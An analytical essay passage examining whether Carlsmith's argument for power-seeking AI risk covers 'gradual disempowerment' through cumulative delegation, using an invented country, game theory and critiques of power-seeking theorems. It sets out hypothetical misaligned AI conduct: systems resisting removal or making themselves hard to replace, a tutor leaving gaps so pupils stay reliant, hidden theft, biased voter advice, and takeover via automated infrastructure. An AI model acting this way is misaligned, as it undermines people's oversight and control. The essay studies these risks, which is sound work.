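Premise 4 is about deployed AI systems, so the definition of deployment matters. Carlsmith defined it as the point at which a system leaves the laboratory and gains influence over the real world, even if only through people who follow its instructions. He granted that deployment can be "an ongoing process, influenced by many individual decisions" to give a system somewhat more influence, but for simplicity he treated it as a single point, like a product launch.

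This simplification does little harm to his own argument. He wants to know whether a system will seek power while its developers can still contain it or only after it has gained influence outside, and a launch date separates the two well enough. But it hides most of what matters in delegation. The supermarket chain's purchasing system might gain its authority like this:

| Year | What the system does | What people still do |
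|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suggests suppliers | Place every order |
| 2 | Places orders under $1,000 | Place all larger orders |
| 3 | Places orders up to $100,000 | Check one order in twenty |
| 4 | Negotiates prices and signs contracts | Read a monthly summary |
| 5 | Decides which products the chain sells | Deal with complaints |

The chain launched the system in year 1. If managers followed its suggestions, the system was already deployed by Carlsmith's definition, although the chain had not yet delegated anything to it. The chain delegated in later stages and could have stopped at any of them.

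Carlsmith described decision-makers weighing the benefits of a deployment, such as profit, prestige and keeping up with competitors, against the chance that the system will seek power. In the invented country, each small grant of authority would easily pass that test, because the systems are practically PS-aligned and no single grant has much effect on society. Labour's share of national income there fell by 45 percentage points in fifteen years. If 9,000 decisions contributed equally, each lowered it by 0.005 points.

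Carlsmith recognised that small effects can add up. He compared risky deployments to carbon emissions, where the emitter gets the benefit and everyone shares the harm. He also thought that many uncoordinated systems could together cause a catastrophe even if no single deployment was responsible. This is close to cumulative delegation, except that in his version each deployment adds a small risk that an AI system will misbehave. In the invented country, each grant of authority takes away a little human influence because the system works well.

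Treating deployment as a process also shows how delegation could make Carlsmith's own scenario more likely. Whether a system is practically PS-aligned depends on the inputs it will receive, and a system given more authority will receive new ones. A purchasing system may handle $1,000 orders perfectly, but that doesn't show what it would do if it could sign a ten-year contract that would make it very expensive to replace.

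Carlsmith used an analogy in which scientists breed chimpanzees that are cleverer than people. The chimpanzees live in a laboratory, where they design vaccines and military strategies in return for food and entertainment. People all over the world start to use them because nobody wants to lose an election or a war for lack of their advice. As people rely on the chimpanzees more, the animals have more opportunities to gain by taking power. The same could happen with AI systems that behaved well at first. Delegation could therefore lead to misaligned power-seeking, but people could lose their influence through delegation even without such power-seeking.

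### Premise 4: power-seeking that does great damage

Premise 4 requires four conditions: some deployed APS systems seek power, they do so in ways their designers did not intend, they do so because of problems with their objectives, and the impact is high. Carlsmith suggests more than $1 trillion of total damage as the threshold for high impact. The invented country clearly fails the first three conditions and almost certainly fails the fourth.

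**Seeking power.** By the end of year fifteen, the country's AI systems have plenty of power. They spend companies' money, shape what people read and direct the police. But they did nothing to get this power, and Carlsmith's definition of power-seeking requires active efforts to gain or keep it. His examples include hacking, making backup copies, misleading people about goals and making people more reliant on AI. The last comes closest to what happened in the country, where people rely heavily on AI, but no system set out to make them reliant. If the tax system had persuaded the ministry to stop training inspectors so that nobody could replace it, that would have been power-seeking. A system might "seek" power in a looser sense just by accepting and using whatever people gave it, but Carlsmith's definition doesn't cover this.

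**Unintended behaviour.** In premise 4, "unintended" describes the ways in which AI systems seek power, not the effects of thousands of decisions by people. Firms wanted their systems to place orders, and the government wanted its systems to collect taxes. The country does not meet this condition merely because nobody intended the combined effect of those decisions.

Carlsmith admits that "unintended" is hard to define. AlphaGo's designers did not foresee each of its moves, for example, but they did intend it to play well. He counts power-seeking as unintended even when developers release a system that they think will probably seek power against their wishes. This broad usage still would not cover the invented country, where no system acts against its designers' wishes. Carlsmith does discuss the broader challenge of making AI's impact on the world good, but he places much of it well outside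 the scope of his report.

A system can become misaligned when it is trained on a faulty objective. Suppose a news publisher wants its system to inform readers but trains it to maximise clicks, because clicks are easier to measure. The system learns to pursue clicks, which is not what the publisher wanted. If another publisher wants clicks, a system that pursues them has the objective its publisher intended, even if it publishes the same misleading headlines and leaves readers no better informed.

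Carlsmith gives a real example of the first publisher's mistake. Developers wanted an AI system to finish a boat race, but they rewarded it for each green block it hit on the course, so it learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. The firms in the invented country, by contrast, wanted lower costs, and their systems lowered costs. If the result is objectionable, the fault lies in what the firms wanted, or in the competition that made them want it.

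Carlsmith was prepared to give up this condition. Since it can be hard to tell whether a failure comes from a system's objectives, he suggested that researchers might stop talking about alignment and look at catastrophic behaviour "whatever its source". But the invented country still would not meet premise 4 unless he also dropped the requirement that AI systems seek power.

Carlsmith compares his threshold of a trillion dollars of damage with the cost of past disasters. He puts the Chernobyl nuclear accident at about $770 billion, and cites an estimate of $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States. These disasters killed people, stopped them from working or destroyed property, whereas the economy of the invented country grew.

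Suppose national income starts at $1 trillion and grows by 5 per cent a year for fifteen years, while labour's share falls from 60 to 15 per cent. National income would rise to about $2.08 trillion, but total wages would fall from $600 billion to about $312 billion. If the government made up the difference with $288 billion in household allowances, an economist trying to measure the damage would find that national income had more than doubled and that households had as much money as before.

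Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of apparent prosperity, and they recommend other measurements. For example, governments could track the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, or the amount of money the systems spend without supervision.

Lost influence can be valued in money. If the country's citizens would pay more than $1 trillion to regain control of their society, then losing it has cost them more than $1 trillion. This is a reasonable way to measure the loss, and Carlsmith gives the $1 trillion figure only as an example of high impact. But the damage must also result from misaligned power-seeking, so the country would still fail the other three conditions.

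Carlsmith gave premise 4 a probability of only 65 per cent partly because companies and governments have strong incentives to prevent failures that cost trillions of dollars. Those incentives do not apply to a loss of influence that causes no visible damage and comes with higher profits and tax revenue.

### If instrumental convergence is false

Carlsmith's case for premises 3 and 4 relies heavily on instrumental convergence, the claim that capable planners with very different goals tend to seek power. If delegation is a separate route to disempowerment, it should still be able to disempower people even if that claim is false.

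Some researchers have tried to prove versions of instrumental convergence mathematically. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that two of the best-known attempts do not show that AI systems are likely to seek power to a catastrophic degree.

In the earlier one, from 2015, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares imagine an agent that can move resources between regions of the universe. It cares about some regions more than others and tries to maximise their total value. They prove that it will take resources from a region it does not care about whenever it can use them to gain more elsewhere. It will also take resources from a region it does care about if the best and worst states of that region differ in value by at most *c* and the gain elsewhere is greater than *c*.

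Thorstad does not find this surprising, and compares it to how he cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. The model leaves open how much an AI system would care about people, which is the question that matters. If designers made the system value the human region highly, the same theorems would predict that it would take resources from elsewhere and bring them to people.

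The later attempt, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, is a rigorous version of the argument that agents will want to keep their options open. They define the power of being in a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

R(*s*) is the reward for being in the state, and V\*(*s*) is the total reward the agent can get by acting as well as possible from then on, including R(*s*). The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(*s*) because power concerns what the agent can still achieve, and the fraction at the front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

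Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options tend to have more power. "Tend to" means that, of all the ways to shuffle rewards among the states, at least as many favour the state with more options as favour the one with fewer. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, so most reward functions give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad answers with an invented place called Dreamland, which the agent can never leave once it enters. Dreamland contains a huge number of connected states, and in each of them the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it offers more options than the rest of the environment, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going there.

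A defender of the theorem could reply that an intelligent agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much the same. But then the number of options is a poor guide to what intelligent agents will do, which also undermines the argument about shutdown. If the defender instead accepts that most agents would go to Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make those agents harmless.

Thorstad also objects that we can infer little from the number of bad options about how an agent with even moderate moral motivation will act. Someone who meets an old lady can help her, or can mug, insult or murder her. Most of these options are terrible, but that is no reason to expect a decent person to choose one.

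Dreamland is a strong objection to arguments that only count options. Instrumental convergence could still be true, because AI systems might learn to seek power for reasons the theorems leave out. Experiments with real systems are better evidence of whether this happens than either the theorems or their failure.

If convergence is false and no AI system ever wants power, premises 3 and 4 lose most of their support. Nothing changes in the invented country, though, because people's reasons for delegating there did not depend on what the AI systems wanted. Firms replaced their managers because they would otherwise have lost customers, and the government replaced its tax inspectors because the AI system caught more evasion.

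People's reasons for delegating resemble instrumental convergence. A supermarket, a charity and an army have very different goals, but each could achieve more of them with faster, cheaper purchasing. As with AI systems, showing that something would be useful does not prove that anyone will do it. A charity might keep its human staff because it cares about them, but a supermarket has less freedom to do the same because it could lose its customers to a cheaper rival.

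Thorstad's distinction between pursuing power and pursuing it to a catastrophic degree is harder for Kulveit and colleagues to answer. Nearly every organisation may have good reasons to delegate some decisions, but it does not follow that they will all delegate so many that people can never take them back.

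## Premises 5 and 6: permanent disempowerment and existential catastrophe

If every country followed the same path as the invented one, and voters everywhere tried and failed to put people back in charge, nearly everyone would permanently lose their influence. Premise 5 would still be false, even though this is the outcome it describes.

### The outcome and its cause

Premise 5, in Carlsmith's wording, is that "some of this power-seeking" will scale until it has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity. "This" refers to the misaligned power-seeking in premise 4, which doesn't occur in the imagined world and so can't scale there. Premise 5 specifies both an outcome and its cause, but delegation could lead to the same outcome without misaligned power-seeking.

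Carlsmith's 40 per cent probability for premise 5 also assumes a particular cause, misaligned power-seeking that has already done enormous damage. It reflects his doubts about whether the world would respond effectively at that point, so it can't be used to estimate how often people would recover from delegation.

The words "in aggregate" mean that the misaligned systems would not need a common plan. They could compete with each other, cooperate when it suited them, and still together leave people with no power.

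However, "in aggregate" only allows for adding up acts of misaligned power-seeking. If 9,000 purchasing systems each hid a little of their owners' money for their own use, premise 5 could cover the total. But when the systems do what their owners asked, there is no misaligned power-seeking to add up. People's lost influence still accumulates, but it does not count towards premise 5.

Cases that combine delegation and power-seeking are harder to classify. Suppose people delegate nine tenths of their important decisions over forty years, and a few misaligned systems then seize the remaining tenth and stop people from taking anything back. Premise 5 would be true, because power-seeking completed the loss and made it permanent. But an investigator who looked only for power-seeking would miss the delegation that caused most of the loss.

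Premise 5 probably doesn't cover human oligarchies either. If 10,000 owners kept control of the AI systems that run the world's firms and armies, the rest of the world's 8 billion people would have lost their influence. But Carlsmith's test is "whether *humans* have been left out", and the owners are human.

### Disempowerment without a takeover

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales defines a takeover as AI systems actively seizing power and thereby disempowering humanity. He mentions two other routes to disempowerment but sets them aside. A group of people could use AI to seize power over everyone else, or people could use AI in so many places that the world became too complex for them to understand and shape. The second route is similar to cumulative delegation.

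Bales also argues that AI systems could gain much more power without people losing any. If one person gains illegitimate power *over* another, the other must lose power, but everyone's power *to* do things can grow at once, as when a researcher gets rich by curing cancer and the patients regain their health. Carlsmith defines power as whatever helps agents pursue their objectives, which is power *to* do things. So the step from premise 4 to premise 5 needs a further argument, for example that AI systems would take resources people need, or would control people to stop them from interfering.

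Delegation is less open to this objection. When a ministry gives an AI system the final decision on benefit claims, its officials lose the authority to make that decision, though they may gain power in other ways, such as through more money or free time.

Bales distinguishes three forms of disempowerment. *Domination* is illegitimate power over people, *incapacitation* is the loss of the ability to build a good life, and *disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. In year fifteen, people in the invented country can still build good lives, and no AI system is forcing them to do anything. But they have lost most of their influence over the country's direction, so they are well on the way to disenfranchisement.

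Bales mainly expects disenfranchisement from AI systems whose goals cover long periods and large scales. A system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, forever, has a reason to control civilisation, unlike one that only has to advise on a single share purchase in the next minute. In a footnote, though, he allows that many systems with narrow goals could together disenfranchise humanity "without the systems aiming at this end". He leaves that possibility for others to study, and it is what happens in the invented country.

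Disempowerment may not require AI to end up in control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people can lose control without AI gaining it. For example, if automated trading made food prices swing wildly, a government might no longer be able to guarantee cheap bread, even though no AI system had any goal for the price of bread.

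Leonard Dung (2024), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, reaches a broader conclusion than Carlsmith but relies on a similar cause. Dung counts humanity as permanently disempowered if it can never again determine its own future, which could happen through delegation. But his premises are that by 2100 people will be able to build AI capable of disempowering humanity, that they will build it, that some of it will be misaligned, and that some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity. The last step, that it will succeed, is almost true by definition, because Dung calls a system capable only if it would succeed when it tried. This moves most of Carlsmith's premise 5 into Dung's first premise. Neither argument covers disempowerment through delegation in a society where no AI system tries to disempower anyone.

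### Correction when nothing seems to fail

Carlsmith thinks premise 5 is more likely to be false than true, mainly because people may notice misaligned power-seeking and stop it. He calls this *correction*. It could be as easy as shutting down a system that tried to open a Bitcoin wallet, or as hard as removing one that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers.

He expects some early failures to serve as *warning shots*. A fairly weak system might lie to its operators, break out of a test environment or access accounts without permission, and researchers could study the problem while it was still easy to contain. After more serious failures, companies might recall products, and governments might pass laws, sign agreements or ban some automated systems. In the past, nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power.

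Carlsmith does not think warning shots alone would be enough. People can recognise a problem without being able to solve it, more capable systems will be better at hiding what they are doing, and some developers will carry on regardless. He compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, the highest levels of government began paying attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began forming in the 1980s, but the problem was still getting worse when he wrote in 2021.

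Delegation is easier to detect than a scheming AI system, because nobody is hiding it. In the invented country, labour's share of income falls by an average of three percentage points a year, which economists would soon notice. But the country's apparent prosperity would give the public little reason for alarm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as the work of many agents with no "single defining event". By contrast, the hacking test in which Claude Mythos 5 affected real organisations can be dated and investigated.

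A government that did react might treat the wrong problem. Carlsmith warns that if developers punish a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. Similarly, the invented country's household allowance prevents poverty, the most visible effect of delegation, without giving people their influence back.

Small failures could speed up delegation. If a purchasing system overpays for coffee, the supermarket chain will probably fix it or buy a better one, which weakens the case for bringing back human managers. A frightening failure could instead lead to a ban on some automated systems, which would return their work to people. So if engineers solve alignment early, people may have fewer occasions to reconsider how much they have delegated.

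Delay would also make correction harder. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes institutions that respond to whatever attracts the most attention and come to see human deliberation as a slow, expensive obstacle. As they delegate more to AI, people gradually lose the skills they would need to challenge decisions.

But people do not always wait for a disaster. Jedlička stresses that they act on their interpretation of events, which may differ from the facts. If enough customers believe a sound bank is about to fail, they will withdraw their money and it will fail. Similarly, people who believed they were losing control of their country might resist delegation even during an economic boom. Carlsmith's own example of human cloning supports this, since countries have avoided it mainly for ethical reasons, without needing an accident to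 persuade them.

Cloning was easy to give up, though, because it offered firms and armies very little. Giving up AI that cuts costs would be much harder. Societies can therefore correct a problem when nothing visibly fails, but they would probably need a political movement or a rule agreed in advance. For example, a parliament could commit to holding a public inquiry if AI systems made more than half of the country's large investment decisions.

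### How delegation could help a takeover

Delegation affects premise 5 in one way, by making it easier for a misaligned system to take power. Carlsmith points out that such a system could control automated factories, laboratories, weapons, vehicles and electrical grids more easily than ones that need human workers. To seize a power station with 200 staff, for example, it would have to persuade, pay, trick or threaten enough of them to keep the station running. If the station were fully automated, the system would only need to control the software. Carlsmith expects much more of the world's infrastructure to be automated by the time APS systems exist.

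Delegation could also help a misaligned system in less physical ways. A system that already manages a company's money can control large sums without stealing them. If AI systems also check the company's accounts, a misaligned system may be able to hide a theft without deceiving any humans.

Carlsmith thinks humanity's position would be "tenuous" if nearly all of the most capable systems were seeking power in misaligned ways and if those systems controlled most scientific, technological and economic growth. People could hand over that control by delegating, well before any system misbehaved. A misaligned system with long-term goals might behave well for years because open power-seeking was not yet worth the risk, and its good record would encourage people to give it more authority.

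Bales counts the voluntary handover of power among the claims that matter most to the case for a takeover. Dung gives two examples of how it might happen. Companies have connected language models to the internet, and some people want to give AI access to military equipment.

A simple calculation shows the effect on premise 5. Suppose premises 1 to 4 are true, and that premise 5 is then 55 per cent likely in a heavily automated world and 25 per cent likely in any other. If the two kinds of world are equally likely, the overall probability is

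0.5 × 55% + 0.5 × 25% = 40%

which matches Carlsmith's figure. If further delegation makes a heavily automated world 80 per cent likely, the probability becomes

0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 25% = 49%

The inputs are invented, but the probability rises whenever automation makes a takeover easier overall. Some delegation could make a takeover harder. Carlsmith expects future defences against misaligned AI to include other AI systems, and a good system might notice an intruder in the grid's software faster than a tired engineer would. That is a reason to delegate some security work, but not to build weapons that can operate without people.

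### Chosen and unchosen disempowerment

Premise 6 is that the disempowerment in premise 5 would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gives this a probability of 95 per cent, but he limits it to disempowerment that is permanent and unintentional. He thinks sharing power with AI may be right, as long as it is "a path we *chose*, on purpose, with full knowledge". He fears AI agents that force it on people. In the invented country, no AI system forces people to do anything, but nobody chooses the overall result either.

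A result can be unintentional even if people intended every step towards it. Suppose the fishing crews on a lake each decide to catch a few more fish, and the fish die out. No crew intended to empty the lake, and most people would call that result unintentional even if a biologist had warned the crews. Carlsmith uses the word similarly in premise 4, where power-seeking can be unintended even though the developers expected it. *Dimensional Characterization* also classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional.

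The crews could have chosen differently with a way to decide together. Chin and colleagues observe that a group can lose control because its members are unable to come together and choose goals. Humanity has no established procedure for deciding how much to delegate to AI, but a country does, and how it uses that procedure affects whether its people have chosen their own disempowerment.

**An informed referendum.** Suppose the invented country votes on the whole plan in year one, after two years of debate. Voters know that labour's share of income will fall to 15 per cent and that nobody will be able to reverse the change, and 70 per cent vote in favour. They give up their influence on purpose, so the case falls outside premise 6 as Carlsmith limits it.

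A vote to delegate permanently could still be an existential catastrophe. That depends on how much it reduces the value of humanity's possible futures, and a well-informed majority can make a terrible decision. The vote would also bind the 30 per cent who opposed it and everyone born afterwards. If rival countries had already delegated, some voters might have said yes only because they were afraid of becoming poor. Carlsmith wants people to keep control until they have "the maturity to really understand what is at stake", and two years of debate may not be enough. A vote to delegate for ten years and then decide again would be much safer, provided people could still act on the second vote.

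**Drift.** The original story has no referendum. No election offered voters a choice about the whole process, although one could argue that they consented by re-electing the governments that delegated. Their loss of influence would be unintentional, and if it also turned out to be permanent, it would have both features that Carlsmith's concern in premise 6 requires, even though premises 4 and 5 were false.

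**A vote taken on AI advice.** Now suppose the referendum takes place in year fifteen, and most voters ask an AI assistant what to do. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who come to rely on AI advice, and voters could do the same. Whether the voters have really chosen depends on the advice:

- If the assistants recommend delegation because they want power for themselves, this is misaligned power-seeking, and Carlsmith's argument could cover it. He warns that such systems might even appeal to people's moral concern for AI, whether or not that concern was justified.
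- If the assistants explain the arguments honestly and accurately, the voters may understand the decision better than they would have from newspapers. This is close to an informed referendum.
- If the assistants favour delegation because the companies that own them profit from it, no AI system is misaligned, but the voters do not have full knowledge.

A useful test is whether people would have voted the same way if they had known everything that the assistants and their owners knew. The test allows people to rely on experts. A patient can choose an operation without understanding all of the surgery, but not if the surgeon hides the main risk. The test would be hard to apply in year fifteen, however, because voters who wanted to check an assistant's advice might only have other assistants to ask.

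### Comfort without influence

Premise 6 is most doubtful for relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off. Carlsmith's 95 per cent estimate for this premise assumes that misaligned systems have taken over. He considers ways the future might still go well, such as those systems being happy or partly sharing human values, but he does not rely on them. The 95 per cent does not apply to the invented country, which has a better starting point because its AI systems already do what their owners ask.

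There is a serious case that comfortable disempowerment would not be a catastrophe. Most people today have almost no influence over the direction of civilisation, and many of them live well. If AI ran a country with less corruption and fewer wars, its people might welcome the change. The value of human control also depends on who has it. Bales notes that a cruel dictator losing control is different from a democracy losing it. Carlsmith claims only that humans should not lose control before they understand what is at stake, not that they have a deep right to power over AI.

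However, everyone having little influence is very different from one person having little. A citizen who cannot stop a bad policy alone can still benefit when other people stop it. If nobody could stop bad policies, even a small mistake might last forever. Bales adds that people who care whether humanity survives currently make many important decisions, and that disenfranchisement would remove this safeguard against extinction.

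He also imagines a future in which people keep most of the Earth's resources and live well, while AI systems control the rest of the Milky Way. He leaves open whether this would count as disempowerment, since that depends partly on whether the AI systems build something good. If they filled the galaxy with something worthless, humanity would have lost almost everything it might have achieved, even if people on Earth were comfortable.

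An existential catastrophe concerns the futures that humanity could *realistically* reach, which are fewer than those it could choose in principle. Carlsmith observes that even a totalitarian regime could choose a very good future if it wanted to, just as a person could jump out of a window but almost certainly won't. In that broader sense, the invented country loses no futures, because its constitution still allows voters to put people back in charge. But if firms, publishers and the need for the household allowance would make every attempt fail, the futures that depend on success are out of reach in practice.

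Comfort therefore does not rule out a catastrophe. But as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, delegation alone does not prove that people have lost their influence permanently. By year fifteen, people in the invented country have lost most of their influence, and the new government's attempt to reverse course in year sixteen will test whether they can regain it.

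## Whether power that was handed over counts as power that AI seeks

If the government elected in year sixteen fails to put people back in charge, something must have stopped it, perhaps the AI systems. In that case, the systems would have tried to keep power even though they never tried to gain it, and the six premises might cover the invented country after all.

Writers on gradual disempowerment disagree about how much it depends on faulty AI. Kulveit and colleagues write that it need not come from "a deliberate scheme or power-grab by AI systems". *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online response, accepts that people could lose power without any AI explicitly seeking it, but argues that the ways this could happen "still rely on AI being misaligned" and are much less worrying than power-seeking.

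Even if that is right, it does not show that the six premises cover delegation, because a system can be misaligned without seeking power, like the grid controller that favours town A. Carlsmith leaves catastrophes from that kind of misalignment out of his estimate, so a defender of the premises has to show that the systems seek power.

### A broad reading of power-seeking

Read literally, premise 4 requires active efforts that no system in the country made in the first fifteen years. But several passages in Carlsmith's report suggest a broader reading:

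- His examples of power-seeking include increasing human reliance on AI, and people in the country came to rely on AI for nearly everything.
- His definition covers efforts to maintain power as well as to gain it. The grid controller would be seeking power if it resisted removal, even though its designers put it in charge of the grid.
- He writes that a misaligned system's main route to power could be peaceful, such as providing valuable goods and services. In a footnote, he adds that such systems might eventually operate in the open, perhaps with some human support.
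- He observes that few people would devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. If that counts as power-seeking, a defender could argue, so does accepting control of a tax office.

The cheque is weaker evidence than it looks, because the person who crosses the street wants the money, whereas a tax system may do its job without any aim concerning its own position. The remark about goods and services describes how a system that already seeks power might get it, and does not imply that every system with satisfied customers seeks power. The list of examples is also limited to what AI systems are "trying to" do where their designers did not intend it.

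The point about maintaining power is much stronger, because it applies however a system got its power. If people put a system in charge of tax collection, it can still seek power later by refusing to give up the job.

Growing reliance is harder to classify because it can have several causes. For example, a payroll system might store its records in a format no other software can read, so that an employer would need two years to replace it.

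- If the system chose the format to make itself hard to replace, and its designers did not want that, this is misaligned power-seeking.
- If the company that sells the system chose the format to keep its customers, the company is seeking power and the system is doing what its designers intended.
- If an engineer chose the format because it saved storage space, nobody was seeking power at all.

A system could also learn to cultivate reliance without anyone wanting it to. Carlsmith describes an AI system that learns to solve mazes in which a green arrow always marks the exit. It may learn to look for green arrows instead of exits, and will then go the wrong way when the arrow is somewhere else. Similarly, if developers want a tutoring system that helps pupils but keep whichever version pupils use most, that version might have learned to aim at being needed, and might leave gaps in its explanations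 so that pupils come back. Kulveit and colleagues cite a related warning from Christiano that training can produce "greedy" patterns that try to expand their own influence.

If many important systems behaved like this tutor, the premises could cover the result even if no system planned a takeover. *Position*, the conference version, describes disempowerment "without any coordinated power-seeking", so the thesis allows for many systems seeking power separately, and premise 5 counts the combined effect of their power-seeking. But even the broad reading does not cover a tax system that hides nothing and is given more work because it does the work well.

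### The argument from taking power back

A defender can concede that such a system did not seek its power, and argue from the permanence of the loss instead. Carlsmith does not set this argument out himself, so the following version is a reconstruction:

1. If people lose their influence permanently, some attempt to get it back must fail.
2. When people make that attempt, the AI systems either resist or do not.
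3. If the systems resist, they are trying to keep power in ways their designers did not intend, so premise 4 is true.
4. If the systems do not resist, people get their influence back, so the loss was not permanent.

People could then permanently lose their influence only if AI systems sought power. "Gradual Disempowerment" would describe an unusual way for Carlsmith's scenario to begin, and Carlsmith's premises would cover it.

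The emphasis on permanence is reasonable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that people who have delegated may still have the right to decide, other ways of doing the work, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A defender can say that people have all three as long as the AI systems are willing to step aside.

Step 4 draws on section 1.2.4 of Carlsmith's report, which explains his focus on power-seeking. He contrasts it with the damage from a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown, which he calls passive. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it is not trying to spread or to defeat the people cleaning it up. Pathogens and computer viruses are closer to what he fears because they copy themselves well, but they cannot plan. A capable power-seeking system would study the clean-up effort and work against it. Harm from a system that does not seek power should therefore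 be easier to correct.

This supports a weaker claim than step 4. Let L be a permanent loss of influence and R be resistance by misaligned AI systems. Section 1.2.4 gives good reasons to believe that

P(L | not R) < P(L | R)

whereas step 4 requires that

P(L | not R) = 0

Carlsmith finds it "much harder to see" how people would fail to correct the problem if no system fought back, but he does not claim that failure is impossible. To refute the argument from taking power back, a critic needs to show only one realistic way people could fail without misaligned resistance. Four invented versions of the country's later history offer possible examples.

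### Nobody tries

In one version, the reforming party loses the election in year sixteen and dissolves. Polls still show that most people would like more say in how the country is run, but the household allowance rises every year and no other party takes up the cause. The AI systems would hand back their work if a government asked, but none does for the next two hundred years.

No AI system is misaligned here, and nobody tries to reverse the loss, so no attempt fails. Whether this refutes step 1 depends on what "permanently" means. If it means that the loss lasts forever, step 1 is false, since that can happen without anyone trying to reverse it. If it means that people could not reverse the loss even if they tried, step 1 is easier to defend, but the country may not have suffered a permanent loss.

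*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* expresses this difference with H, a number between 0 and 1 for how much influence people have at a given time, and Q, the probability that they will avoid losing it for good. H is clearly low in this version of the country, but Q could still be high because people can vote to restore their influence. However, it is doubtful that a remedy is realistic if nobody will ever use it. In defining existential catastrophe, Carlsmith similarly leaves unresolved whether a future is still open to people who could choose it but almost certainly won't.

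The reason nobody tries to take power back also matters. If people understand their situation and are content, they may have chosen it, in which case premise 6 would not apply. If they are unhappy but cannot agree on what to take back, they have not chosen it. Kulveit and colleagues quote a scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which people hand over control under competitive pressure and never agree on when or how much to slow down. If the AI systems kept the subject out of the news to protect their own position, this would be misaligned power-seeking, since Carlsmith's examples include manipulating public discussion and politics.

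This case is therefore a weak counterexample. It shows that people can lose influence for a very long time even when AI is cooperative, but a defender can fairly reply that people who have a working remedy have not yet lost everything.

### People no longer know how

Suppose the reforming party wins and orders the tax system to hand its work to human inspectors. The system complies the same day. It transfers every file, answers every question and offers to train the new staff. But the country needs 12,000 inspectors, and only 300 people still know how to do the job.

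If each experienced inspector can train four others in five years, and nobody retires, the number of inspectors grows like this:

| Years after the order | Trained inspectors |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 5 | 1,500 |
| 10 | 7,500 |
| 15 | 37,500 |

The country would have enough inspectors within fifteen years, and sooner if the AI system taught some of them. Lost skills can delay a recovery for a long time, but they do not make it impossible, because people can learn them again.

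Lost understanding is a more serious obstacle. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI systems might write laws too complex for people to follow without AI, and that financial markets might move too fast for people to take part. Officials reviewing an AI system's decisions might need other AI systems to explain them. No person could be trained to check a million transactions a second. The country could still replace its tax code with one people can understand and slow its markets to a human pace, but it would collect less tax and its firms would earn less.

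Those costs could defeat the reform before the new inspectors finished their training. Suppose tax revenue falls by a fifth in the first three years, the government cuts the household allowance, and voters remove that government in year twenty. A second government tries the reform again in year forty, when even fewer people remember the old system, and loses office for the same reason. The AI systems were not misaligned if they did exactly what both governments asked.

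Two failures would not prove that the loss was permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the same point about societies that have collapsed. Failing to recover by a particular date does not show that recovery is impossible, and a claim of permanence has to explain why it would remain impossible. A more patient government might save up for the transition or bring back human inspectors one region at a time. So ignorance would probably make the loss permanent only in combination with some other obstacle.

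The verdict would change if the AI system had caused the ignorance in order to protect itself, for example by leaving steps out of its manuals or by advising the ministry to close the training college. Weakening people's ability to respond is one of Carlsmith's examples of power-seeking.

### A rival country would win

Suppose instead that people have kept their skills, but a hostile neighbour with an equally large economy also runs on AI. The neighbour's economy grows by 5 per cent a year. If the invented country goes back to human managers and officials, its own will grow by 2 per cent. After 25 years, the neighbour's economy would be about twice as large as the invented country's, and the neighbour could afford to spend about twice as much on its army, so the government abandons the reform.

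Both countries might prefer a world in which people were in charge everywhere. The table gives each outcome a value from 0 to 4, with the invented country's value first:

| | Neighbour reverses | Neighbour keeps delegating |
|---|---|---|
| **Invented country reverses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Invented country keeps delegating** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The invented country does better by continuing to delegate, whatever its neighbour does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the neighbour reverses, and 1 instead of 0 if the neighbour keeps delegating. The neighbour faces the same choice, so both keep delegating and get 1, although they would each have got 3 if both had reversed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

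Every AI system in both countries could be practically PS-aligned, in that it would step aside if its government asked, but neither government can ask without falling behind the other. Kulveit and colleagues expect this problem. They write that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to keep people in charge, the countries where people have the least influence may have the most powerful economies. They also cite MacInnes and co-authors, who argued in 2024 that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

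Carlsmith himself gives reasons to doubt step 4. He says developers who make sacrifices for safety can fall behind reckless ones, and that people who could remove a misaligned system might be unwilling to accept the disruption, which could extend to shutting down the internet. If disruption can deter people from removing a system that behaves badly, it can also deter them from removing one that behaves well. Climate change, which he uses as a comparison, has been hard to stop even though carbon dioxide does not actively resist efforts to cut emissions.

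A defender could answer that countries can escape the dilemma with a treaty. If the treaty penalised delegating by 2 points, reversing would be better whatever the other side did. A country that reversed would get 3 instead of 2 if the other side also reversed, and 0 instead of -1 if it didn't. Countries have made agreements like this before, but this one would be unusually hard to check, because a ministry could employ thousands of officials who signed whatever an AI system drafted, and an inspector would still see people at every desk. Kulveit and his co-authors add that the incentive to get round a restriction grows with the value it sacrifices.

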